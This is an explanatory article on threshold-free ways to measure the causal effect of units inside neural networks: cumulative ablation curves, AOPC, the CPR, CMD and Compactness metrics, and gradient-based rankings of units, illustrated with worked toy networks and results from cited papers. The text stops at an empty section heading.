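# Threshold-free measurement of the causal effect of units inside neural networks

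## What is the causal effect of a unit, and where does a threshold enter?

A modern neural network computes its output through millions of small internal parts. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts produce a given behaviour. Their basic experiment is to interfere with a part and see whether the output changes. Because there are so many parts, they commonly score every part and report those above a cutoff as responsible. In threshold-free measurement, they instead rank all the parts without a cutoff, remove them cumulatively in that order, and study how the output changes as more are removed.

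### Units and bases

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and its output is the sum of the contributions of several attention heads working in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original length. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which the network uses to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

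The heads' contributions in a layer are added together, so deleting one term removes one head and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, use this to switch off single heads in five models with 128 to 1,152 heads each. In an image classifier such as ResNet-50, the usual unit is a channel, a filter that scans the picture and produces a map of where it responds. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, treat each channel as one neuron.

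A unit is any part of the network that an experimenter can remove on its own, including a connection between parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of units into which an analysis divides the network its basis. The choice of basis can greatly change the size of a circuit, which is a subset of units that carries out a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits about a hundred times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were the coordinates of the MLP block's output.

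Some bases have to be built separately from the network, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a vector of activity as a longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and to reconstruct the vector from that list. Researchers hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept, whereas a neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the leftover error has to count as a unit too. It is unclear whether features are better units than neurons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found them no better for locating a specific concept inside a hidden vector.

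### Why correlation is not enough

The phrase "The keys on the table" calls for the verb "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) use this pair to point out that many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. Recording activity cannot distinguish those neurons from the ones that affect the verb, because the activity of both kinds correlates with the correct verb.

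An intervention can show whether a unit affects a network's output. The experimenter holds the input fixed, sets the unit's activity by hand, and lets the rest of the network run, so any change in the output must come from that unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places correlational and interventional evidence on separate rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. For example, a layer's activity may predict that a model will refuse a request only because an earlier layer drives both the activity and the refusal. An experimenter can rule this out by changing the activity directly and finding that the refusal rate changes.

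In practice, there is a large gap between the information units carry and their effect on the output. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied audio-language models that judge from a recording whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. They silenced the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose firing differed most between healthy and impaired speakers. In three of the five models that qualified for the test, this shifted the decisions far more than silencing random neurons did. Simple classifiers trained on the activity of the selected neurons separated the two groups of speakers very well (0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well, so information about the diagnosis was available almost anywhere in the network, even though control over the answer was not.

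### The ablation effect

Ablation replaces a unit's activity with a value that carries no information about the current input, then runs the rest of the network. Write m for some measure of the output and S for a set of units. The ablation effect of S is

Δ(S) = m(full model) − m(model with S ablated),

averaged over a collection of inputs. For a single unit i it is Δ({i}). A positive value means that the units supported the output, a negative one that they held it back. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, writes the effect in this form. For image classifiers, Oikarinen and Weng combine the change in accuracy with the change in loss. Zero, an average, and the unit's value on some other input are all candidates for the replacement, and they can give different answers.

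For language models, m is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specified wrong answer. The most studied example is indirect-object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Suppose the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the model assigns "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John". If ablating a head reduces the difference to 1, the ratio falls to about 2.7 and the head's ablation effect is 2. At a difference of zero the two names are equally probable, and below zero the wrong name is more probable.

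The wrong answer usually comes from a counterfactual input, a second prompt of the same form with a different correct continuation. For the sentence above, one can change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. For the agreement task, the two prompts use "keys" and "key", and m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". One can also replace the ablated unit's activity with its activity on the counterfactual input.

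The choice of prompts also limits which units the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activity between these prompts reveals units that deal with who the person is, but misses units that establish that the answer should be a country, because their activity is the same in both. The choice of the measure m also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran the same interventions on GPT-2 XL with two measures, and the last token of the sentence's subject looked more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. "The causal effect of a unit" is therefore shorthand for its effect on a particular measure, given particular inputs and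 a particular replacement.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of units is necessary if the behaviour fails once the set is gone. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only the set remains and everything else is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues put both on one scale. Their test of sufficiency is faithfulness:

faithfulness(S) = [m(only S kept) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)].

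Their completeness test measures the same fraction with S ablated and the rest kept. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C responds only if A and B are both active. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. In the second, C responds if A or B is active, so either is sufficient alone and neither is necessary. A researcher who removes one unit at a time finds A and B in the first circuit but misses both in the second.

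"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense in this literature, which is easily confused with the stronger one. Some experiments copy a unit's activity from the original prompt into a run on the counterfactual prompt and check whether the original answer returns, instead of ablating everything outside the set. Kadir and colleagues test single heads this way. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, an imaginary circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and one late neuron restores the answer by itself even though it depends on an earlier attention head and on the word "Peace". It can do this because the copied activity already contains the results of the earlier computation. If the rest of the network were ablated, the neuron would not receive the input it needs.

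### From scores to a responsible set

Measuring Δ({i}) for every unit takes one run of the network per unit, which is slow when there are millions. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects of all units at once. An attribution score is any estimate of how much a unit affects the output.

Thresholded attribution uses a cutoff to turn neurons' scores into a finding. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) follows a typical method. It averages each neuron's score over a set of examples, suppresses the k highest-scoring neurons, and compares the damage with that from suppressing k random neurons. The random control is useful because it shows that the chosen set matters more than an arbitrary one of the same size. But it does little to justify the choice of k, because the top half of the set would probably beat its own random control,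 and so might a set twice as large.

The value of k or the cutoff is usually arbitrary. Han and colleagues take the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, and Zhao and colleagues take the top 0.5% of all MLP neurons. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) uses a cutoff of −5%, acknowledges that it "might be suspected to be arbitrary", and shows that other mild values also separate the selected heads from random ones. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz notes that the public write-up does not explain the number 18. In his own smaller models, he started with groups of 12 neurons, and 4, 7 or 8 of them were enough to change the answer to the same riddle, depending on the model.

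Among these sources, *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) best justifies its choice of k. It tried eight values and chose 10, because masking the neurons at that value hurt the task but left performance on an unrelated science test mostly intact. In effect, it measured eight points on a curve and kept only one.

However a cutoff is chosen, it affects every number computed afterwards, most plainly counts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) counted neurons involved both when a model expresses values unprompted and when a prompt asks for them, and got 5,663 with a top-1% filter and 36,929 with a top-30% filter. Shared neurons outnumbered the unshared kinds at every setting, so the qualitative finding holds, but the number of shared neurons depends on the filter. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the number of features in GPT-2 Small that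 respond to a single word fell from 219 to 164 when the count used each feature's ten strongest tokens instead of its five strongest.

The threshold's role in overlaps is less obvious. Han and colleagues argue that language models are modular, meaning that tasks from one domain (language, formal, physical or social reasoning) share neurons and tasks from different domains mostly do not. They repeated the analysis at four cutoffs. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, averaged over six models. The accuracy losses come from one model, after ablating the neurons selected for a different task.

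| Top share kept | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Ratio | Accuracy loss, same domain | Accuracy loss, different domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The difference between the two kinds of pair is statistically significant in every row, so there is some modularity at every cutoff, though its extent varies. The systems look nearly separate in the first row and heavily shared in the last. Han and colleagues point out that overlap must rise somewhat as sets grow. But two random sets of 5% from the same pool would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% in the last row needs another explanation. They propose that weaker neurons further down the ranking are less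 specialised.

Thresholds cause the most trouble in comparisons between models. Selecting a fixed percentage of units gives the same share in every model, so we cannot tell from it whether one model relies on a few neurons and another on many. The share can vary if we instead select units above a fixed score, but the scale of the scores may also differ between models. Mueller and colleagues, who call the cutoff a hyperparameter, did not want it to affect comparisons between methods, so they measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes and took the area under the resulting curve.

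### Concentrated and distributed behaviour

A behaviour is concentrated if removing a small share of the units destroys it, and distributed if the loss is spread over many units. Zhao and colleagues report a clear case of concentration. In one model, silencing 0.5% of the neurons turned 88% of the correct "healthy" verdicts into "impaired", while silencing random neurons turned 16%.

Ablating units one at a time and listing the effects does not settle the question, as three imaginary networks show. Each has a logit difference of 4 that ablation can remove.

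- In the first, a hundred units contribute 0.04 each. Every single ablation has a tiny effect, and the behaviour is distributed.
- In the second, either of two units can supply the whole 4. Every single ablation has no effect at all, yet removing those two units destroys the behaviour, which makes it concentrated.
- In the third, fifty units form a chain in which each needs the one before. Every single ablation costs the full 4, and the effects add up to 200. Removing one unit is enough to destroy the behaviour, but preserving it takes all fifty.

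Single effects add up to the joint effect only when units act independently, and testing this requires ablating sets of units together. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The single effects predicted the joint effects almost perfectly in groups selected on questions about capital cities, but in groups selected on two-step riddles like the Lion King one, the joint effects were roughly 80% of the sum of the single effects.

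That approach does not scale. Arora and colleagues observe in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account of n units needs 2ⁿ runs of the network, which is more than a trillion for 40 units. Kadir and colleagues use a search that needs fewer runs. It removes heads cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose removal does the most additional damage given those already removed. This search can credit a head whose removal alone has little effect because another head compensates for it. Cumulative removal along a ranking fixed in advance needs even fewer runs, because it tests only one set of each size, or n sets in all. The ranking entirely determines which sets are tested.

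## How is a cumulative ablation curve built and summarised?

Building a cumulative ablation curve and reducing it to one number takes seven steps.

1. Score every unit with an estimate of its effect on the output measure m.
2. Rank the units from the highest score to the lowest, and set the scores aside. Only the order matters from here on. Multiplying every score by ten would change nothing, so two networks no longer need comparable score scales.
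3. Remove the top k units together, or keep the top k and ablate all the others.
4. Run the network on a collection of inputs and average m. These should not be the inputs that produced the scores, since a ranking can fit the quirks of particular examples. The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has separate data for finding circuits and for testing them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of k. Covering every value takes n + 1 runs per input in a network of n units, so researchers usually pick a few sizes.
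6. Normalise both axes. Divide k by n to get a share of the network, and rescale m so that 0 means everything ablated and 1 means the full model.
7. Integrate, which means computing the area under the curve. The usual method is the trapezoidal rule: join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the areas beneath them.

Removing the top k units in step 3 gives a deletion curve, which starts at 1 and ends at 0. Keeping only the top k gives a retention curve, which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the ranking is good and a few units produce most of the effect, the deletion curve falls early and has a small area under it, while the retention curve rises early and has a large area under it.

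When the units are connections, step 3 needs extra care, because a connection contributes nothing if the ablation has cut every path from it to the output. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to start from the output and work backwards, adding influential connections only if they lead into a part of the network that is already in the circuit.

### Two networks with five units

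The arithmetic is easiest when units contribute independently, so that removing several lowers the output by the sum of their individual effects. Suppose network A has five units with effects of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and network B has five units with effects of 0.2 each. Both networks output 1 when intact and 0 when fully ablated.

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
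| A, most important first | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A, least important first | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A, random order (expected) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, any order | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each removal covers a fifth of the horizontal axis. When the most important units are removed first, the trapezoidal rule gives A an area of 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.50 for B. A has the smaller area because its behaviour is concentrated in fewer units.

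A cutoff on the scores gives a much less stable comparison, because which network has more responsible units depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.25 keeps one unit in A and none in B, which wrongly suggests that no unit in B is responsible for the output. A cutoff of 0.15 keeps two units in A and all five in B. Keeping the top 20% of units instead would select one unit in each network, but would not show that A's unit supplies 60% of the output and B's only 20%.

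Removing units in random order gives a reference level. Each unit is equally likely to come at any position, so each removal lowers the output by a fifth of its original value on average in both networks, and the expected area is 0.50 for both. A single random order of A could give an area between 0.25 and 0.75, so the experimenter has to average several orders.

### Which end of the ranking to remove first

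Removing the bottom n − k units leaves the top k. Deleting units from least to most important therefore gives a deletion curve that is the retention curve read from right to left. The two curves have the same area in any network, additive or not. For network A, that area is 0.75.

Deleting the most important units first tests different sets of units than deleting the least important first. In an additive network this second curve adds no information, because the share lost by deleting the top k units equals the share those units would retain on their own, and the areas under the two curves sum to 1. This no longer holds when units duplicate or depend on each other, so it is worth measuring both curves.

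Some researchers combine the two orders into one score. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) subtracts the most-important-first area from the least-important-first area. It stops each curve after the first 20% of removals and divides the area by 0.20 to restore the original scale. As a control, it computes the difference between the areas for two independent random orders, which should be close to zero. Stopping early requires fewer runs, but the score then excludes the effects of later removals.

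Over the full curves, this difference is 0.50 for network A and 0 for network B. B scores 0 because all its units matter equally, so no ranking of them could do better. An uninformative ranking of A's units would also score about 0. The area of a curve depends on both how concentrated the behaviour is and how well the ranking has found the important units, so the two effects cannot be separated from the area alone.

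### From pixel removal to normalised areas

The method began as a test of explanations of a network's input. An image classifier's explanation is often a heatmap that marks the pixels most responsible for the verdict. Samek and colleagues (2016) checked such heatmaps by destroying parts of the picture in order of their supposed importance and recording how fast the classifier's score fell. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it for an input x with N features and a model f as

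AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x with the first i features removed)], for i from 1 to N.

A high AOPC means that the output falls quickly. When units are removed instead of features, AOPC is 0.85 for five-unit network A and 0.60 for five-unit network B. The areas above their trapezoidal curves are 0.75 and 0.50. AOPC is larger because it treats each removal as a full step down instead of a slope, which adds 1/(2N) for N units when the output falls from 1 to 0. This difference is 0.1 with five units and negligible with thousands.

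Researchers working on text call AOPC "comprehensiveness" when they remove the highest-ranked words first, and "sufficiency" when they remove the lowest-ranked first. A high score is good for comprehensiveness, but a low score is good for sufficiency because removing unimportant words should change little.

Edin and colleagues object to comparing these numbers between models. They give the example of two linear models with four inputs, one with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct explanation of each model is known exactly, yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second looks better explained only because it relies on fewer inputs. Interactions between inputs also change the highest and lowest scores that any ranking could reach.

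The effect is large in trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues searched all possible removal orders and found that the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is nearly optimal in the first and poor in the second. They propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

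They then compared rankings before and after the correction across five datasets. In nine of ten comparisons, the order of the models changed more than the order of the explanation methods within a model. On a news dataset, for example, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explanation methods, where 1 means an identical order. Raw areas are therefore usually adequate for choosing between rankings within one network, but unsafe for judging which network has better explanations.

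Finding the limits exactly means trying N! orders. Edin and colleagues also offer a beam search, which builds the orders one removal at a time, keeps only the best B partial orders at each stage, and needs about B × N² runs. With B = 5, this took around a minute for a hundred-word input on a small model, though stable limits on the news dataset required B = 1,000. For 10,000 neurons, even B = 5 would mean 500 million runs per input.

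The correction is also unsuitable for measuring concentration. Network A has a normalised AOPC of 1 when its units are in the right order, but so does any other perfectly ranked network whose units differ at all. In network B every order gives 0.60, so the formula divides zero by zero. Edin and colleagues remove the influence of how many features a model uses because they want to grade the explanation. A researcher who wants to know whether a behaviour depends on few units or many needs to measure that influence, and should keep the raw area and make sure the ranking is good.

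### CPR and CMD

The MIB benchmark carries areas over from input features to circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at a series of circuit sizes. Write f(k) for the faithfulness of the top-ranked share k of the network, with m as the logit difference and everything outside the circuit set to its value on a counterfactual input. From this they define two summaries, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

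CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR is the area under the retention curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. Both use ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The trapezoidal rule turns the ten measurements into an area:

CPR ≈ Σᵢ (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) × [f(kᵢ) + f(kᵢ₊₁)] / 2, for i from 1 to 9.

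If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, as in network A (0.25 and 0.75) and network B (0.50 and 0.50). This equality fails when some units suppress the correct answer. Suppose five independent units have effects of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.3, which sum to 1. The experimenter can keep them in order of signed effect, which puts the harmful unit last, or in order of absolute size, which puts it third.

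| Units kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Absolute order | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Signed order scores better on CPR because it leaves out the harmful unit for as long as possible, which makes the circuit better at the task than the full network. Absolute order scores better on CMD because the circuit soon behaves like the full network, including its flaw. Mueller and colleagues introduced both metrics because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. CPR suits finding which units support a behaviour, while CMD suits finding how the network actually produces its answer, good or bad.

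Comparing different kinds of unit also requires a common measure of size. MIB counts the connections kept. A whole attention head or MLP block counts as all its outgoing connections, and 1% of the coordinates in a block's output counts as 1% of each of those connections. Each whole head or block therefore adds a lot to a circuit's size, so circuits made of them tend to score worse than circuits made of single connections.

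Random circuits provide a check on the scale. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR scores between 0.25 and 0.32 for random circuits on MIB. Mueller and colleagues give CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75 for them, so the two sum to about 1. In an additive network, a random order would have a CPR of 0.50. The lower score means that a random half of a real network recovers much less than half of the behaviour.

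Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what the best or worst possible CPR or CMD is for a realistic network. Edin and colleagues found the same difficulty with AOPC. If CPR is 1.5 in one model and 1.2 in another, we therefore cannot tell which model has the better circuit.

### Two flaws in CPR

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues identify two problems with CPR. The first is that logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness can go far above 1 at some circuit sizes and make up for failures at others. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, their own method reached a CPR of 10.59 when the units were connections. This means that, averaged over circuit size, the retained connections produced more than ten times the full model's logit difference, with both measured from the fully ablated state. A high CPR is expected here because the method learned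 its ranking by maximising logit difference, but a circuit that exceeds the model tenfold is a poor description of how the model works.

A bounded measure does not fully solve this, because the denominator of faithfulness, the full model's score minus the fully ablated model's, can be close to zero. Wu and Barez show this on individual multiple-choice questions. Their score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On one question, the full model scored −0.04, the model given a corrupted question scored −0.16, and a circuit scored 0.10. The denominator is only 0.12, so the circuit's faithfulness is about 2.2. On another question, the model scored higher on the corrupted version (0.39) than on the original (0.17). A circuit that scored 0.09, worse than both, had a faithfulness of 1.32.

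Wu and Barez replace faithfulness with a score that stays between 0 and 1. In the notation above it is

1 − min(|1 − f|, 1).

This score is CMD's distance from the full model at one circuit size, capped at 1 and subtracted from 1. The first circuit scores 0 and the second 0.68. The cap keeps one unusual prompt from dominating an average, but the score doesn't distinguish a circuit that slightly overshoots the full model from one that falls short by the same amount. Averaging m over many prompts before dividing also reduces the influence of any single prompt, provided the model does the task well enough for the averages to differ.

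The second flaw is that CPR computes the area on a linear horizontal axis, although MIB's ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range from 50% to 100% therefore takes up half the axis, while the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up less than a hundredth of it.

| Circuit size | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 33% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 33% |
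| 10% to 50% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% to 100% | 50% | 10% |

The two flaws reinforce each other. Suppose one ranking reproduces the full model with its top 0.1% of units and has a faithfulness of 1 at every size. Its CPR is 0.999. A second ranking has a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 20%, 2 at 50% and 1 at 100%. Its CPR is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.05, which is higher than the first ranking's even though it identifies no small circuit.

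The linear axis also explains the score of random circuits. Arora and colleagues note that a random order has a faithfulness near 0 at half the network and necessarily 1 at the whole network, and that the straight line between those points adds about 0.25 to the score. Part of this 0.25 arises because MIB takes no measurements between 50% and 100%. If a random circuit recovered nothing until 90% of the network was in place, and faithfulness then rose steadily, the true area would be only 0.05. More measurements in the upper half would correct the area, but a linear axis would still give large circuits the same weight.

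The problem is worse in large networks, where most units have little to do with any one behaviour. If we add 95 idle units to each five-unit network, the deletion areas shrink from 0.25 to 0.0125 and from 0.50 to 0.025, and the retention areas rise to 0.9875 and 0.975. The behaviours still differ as much as they did, but both networks now look almost perfectly concentrated. Edin and colleagues suspect the same dilution in long texts, where removing most of the words changes nothing.

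### Compactness

To fix both flaws, Arora and colleagues propose a summary called Compactness. They first replace faithfulness with interchange intervention accuracy, IIA(k). This is the share of prompts on which the original answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual answer when only the top k units keep their original activity. It cannot exceed 1. They then take the area on a logarithmic axis, where k₁ to kₙ are the circuit sizes tested:

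Compactness = [1 / (log kₙ − log k₁)] × Σᵢ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) × [IIA(kᵢ) + IIA(kᵢ₊₁)] / 2.

Going from 1% to 2% of the network now counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. On MIB's grid, a random order that fails at every size below the whole network scores 0.05, which is half the weight of the last interval. In Arora and colleagues' extended set of tasks, random orders score between 0.02 and 0.06.

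A logarithmic axis also restores much of the contrast between the two networks with 95 idle units. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 units, their retention areas are 0.94 and 0.83, a gap of 0.11, compared with 0.0125 on a linear scale.

The choice of summary can change which of two rankings scores better. In the GPT-2 case with a CPR of 10.59, Compactness was 0.74. A gradient-based ranking of the same connections had a lower CPR, 2.02, but a higher Compactness, 0.90, so it was better at finding small circuits that preserve the answer.

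Compactness is based on accuracy, which changes only when the answer flips, so it misses units that raise or lower the model's preference without reversing it. Arora and colleagues concede that logit difference shows such partial effects better. Compactness also depends on the smallest size tested, because the logarithmic axis cannot start at zero. For example, a circuit that works perfectly from 1% of the network upwards and not at all below that scores roughly two-thirds if the axis starts at 0.1%, but roughly half if it starts at 0.01%.

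### Size at a target

A simpler summary is the smallest k at which the curve reaches a target such as 90% of the full model's output. Network A reaches 90% with three units, while network B needs five. The equivalent for the deletion curve is the number of removals needed to eliminate a given share of the output. Removing one unit from A eliminates more than half of its output, while B loses that much only after three removals.

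This summary is not entirely threshold-free, because the target is a cutoff. But the cutoff applies to the output rather than the scores, so 90% of the behaviour means the same thing however the scores are scaled. The result is easier to interpret than an area because it is a number of units. The table gives each summary for the five-unit networks, using every possible size. The Compactness values rest on the assumption that full ablation exactly reverses the logit difference, so the original answer has the higher logit once more than half the output is restored.

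| Summary | Network A | Network B | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 0.25 | 0.50 | Where on the curve the output is lost |
| CPR | 0.75 | 0.50 | Whether excess at some sizes hides failure at others |
| CMD | 0.25 | 0.50 | Whether the circuit does better or worse than the full model |
| Compactness | 1.00 | 0.44 | By how much the right answer wins |
| Smallest k that retains 90% | 3 | 5 | The rest of the curve on either side of the target |

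Network A gets the maximum Compactness because its first unit alone produces the right answer, although restoring the whole output takes all five units.

Size at a target is ambiguous when a curve goes up and down. Four independent units with effects of 1.0, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, kept in that order, give faithfulness values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The curve first reaches 90% with one unit but stays at or above 90% only from the third unit on. Papers that use this summary need to state which of the two they mean. The grid of sizes also limits precision. With MIB's ten sizes, a curve that crosses the target between 20% and 50% could do so anywhere in a range covering 30% of the network.

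The target can also be another curve. Wu and Barez tested a gradient-based ranking on astronomy questions in a small Llama model with 386,713 connections. The ranking did better than a random selection of the same size only once it included about 100,000 connections, or 26% of the network. They then found much smaller circuits on such questions with a different search method, so the large number was due to the ranking rather than the model.

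## In what order should units be removed?

The shape of a cumulative curve depends on both the network and the ranking of its units. A poor ranking makes a behaviour look more distributed than it is, so a gradual decline may only mean that the ranking missed the important units. But if removing ten units destroys a behaviour, that result holds however the experimenter chose them.

To be certain of finding the best order for removing n units, one would have to test all n! orders. Practical methods differ in how many runs of the network they need and in how well they predict the effect of removing many units at once.

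### Measuring units one at a time

The most direct method is to ablate each unit alone, measure its effect Δ({i}), and sort the units by effect. This takes one forward pass per unit per input, so 1,000 units and 500 prompts require 500,000 passes. Networks have far more connections than units, and Mueller and colleagues had enough compute to ablate connections exactly only in their smaller models.

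Ablating units in groups can reduce the number of ablations needed. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, repeatedly split each layer's units in half and ablate each half as a block. They discard a block if ablating it almost certainly flips fewer than 20% of the model's answers, and otherwise split it again. To check the search, they also ablated every candidate singly in some settings. The search used 2.14% as many ablations as this check and found 791 of the 1,198 units above the cutoff, including 129 of the 133 that flipped at least half the answers.

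This shortcut assumes that a group's effect is at least as large as that of its strongest member. The assumption failed when Sovrano and colleagues searched the model Qwen2-7B for units whose removal corrects wrong arithmetic answers. The search found only 11 of the 168 such units. Presumably a large group contains so many useful units that removing it rarely corrects an answer, even if removing one of its members would.

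Exact ablation has a second limitation, which more computing power would not fix. It measures each unit's effect while all the others are intact, so it misses units that can compensate for each other's removal.

One can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from the network's run on the counterfactual prompt and restoring one unit at a time. Arora and colleagues ranked attention heads and MLP blocks both ways. The average CPR (the area under the retention curve) was 1.15 when they ranked units by ablating them one at a time, and 0.28 when they ranked by restoring them, which is no better than a random order. A restored unit can probably do little while the units it works with still carry the counterfactual activity.

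### Estimating effects from gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a unit's activity changes. One backward pass through the network computes it for every unit at once. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the distance the activity would move under ablation. If hᵢ is the unit's activity on the original prompt and h′ᵢ its activity on the counterfactual prompt, the score is

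aᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂hᵢ,

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. If a unit's activity is 2.0 on the original and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated ablation effect is 0.6. The whole network takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, whether it has a hundred units or a million.

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with a unit's activity. Suppose the output is min(1, 2a), where a is the activity, so it rises until a reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. At a = 1 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although ablating the unit to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The softmax function that produces attention weights can saturate in a similar way.

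Integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averaging:

aᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂hᵢ, summed over Z blends of the original and the counterfactual.

One version blends the inputs and lets the network compute everything else, which takes Z backward passes, one per blend. Another blends the activity inside the network one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. Mueller and colleagues used Z = 5. Expected gradients, a related method, needs less computation because it uses one randomly chosen blend per example and averages over many examples.

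RelP (relevance patching) still uses a single backward pass but changes its rules. When a nonlinear operation amounts to multiplying its input by some factor, RelP treats that factor as a constant. It does this for the scaling in layer normalisation, the activation function in MLP blocks, and the attention weights. When two signals are multiplied together, RelP gives each half the credit. The score is again the activity difference times the resulting gradient. In the saturated example, RelP treats the unit as multiplied by a fixed factor of 1 and correctly assigns it the whole output.

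When the attention weights are fixed, units get no credit for affecting the output by changing where a head attends. AttnLRP, a related set of rules, also passes credit back through the computation of those weights. In tests by Arora and colleagues on heads and MLP blocks, AttnLRP had an average CPR of 1.32, compared with 0.72 for RelP. RelP may still be suitable for other units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used it to find small circuits of MLP neurons.

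### Shapley values and greedy re-ranking

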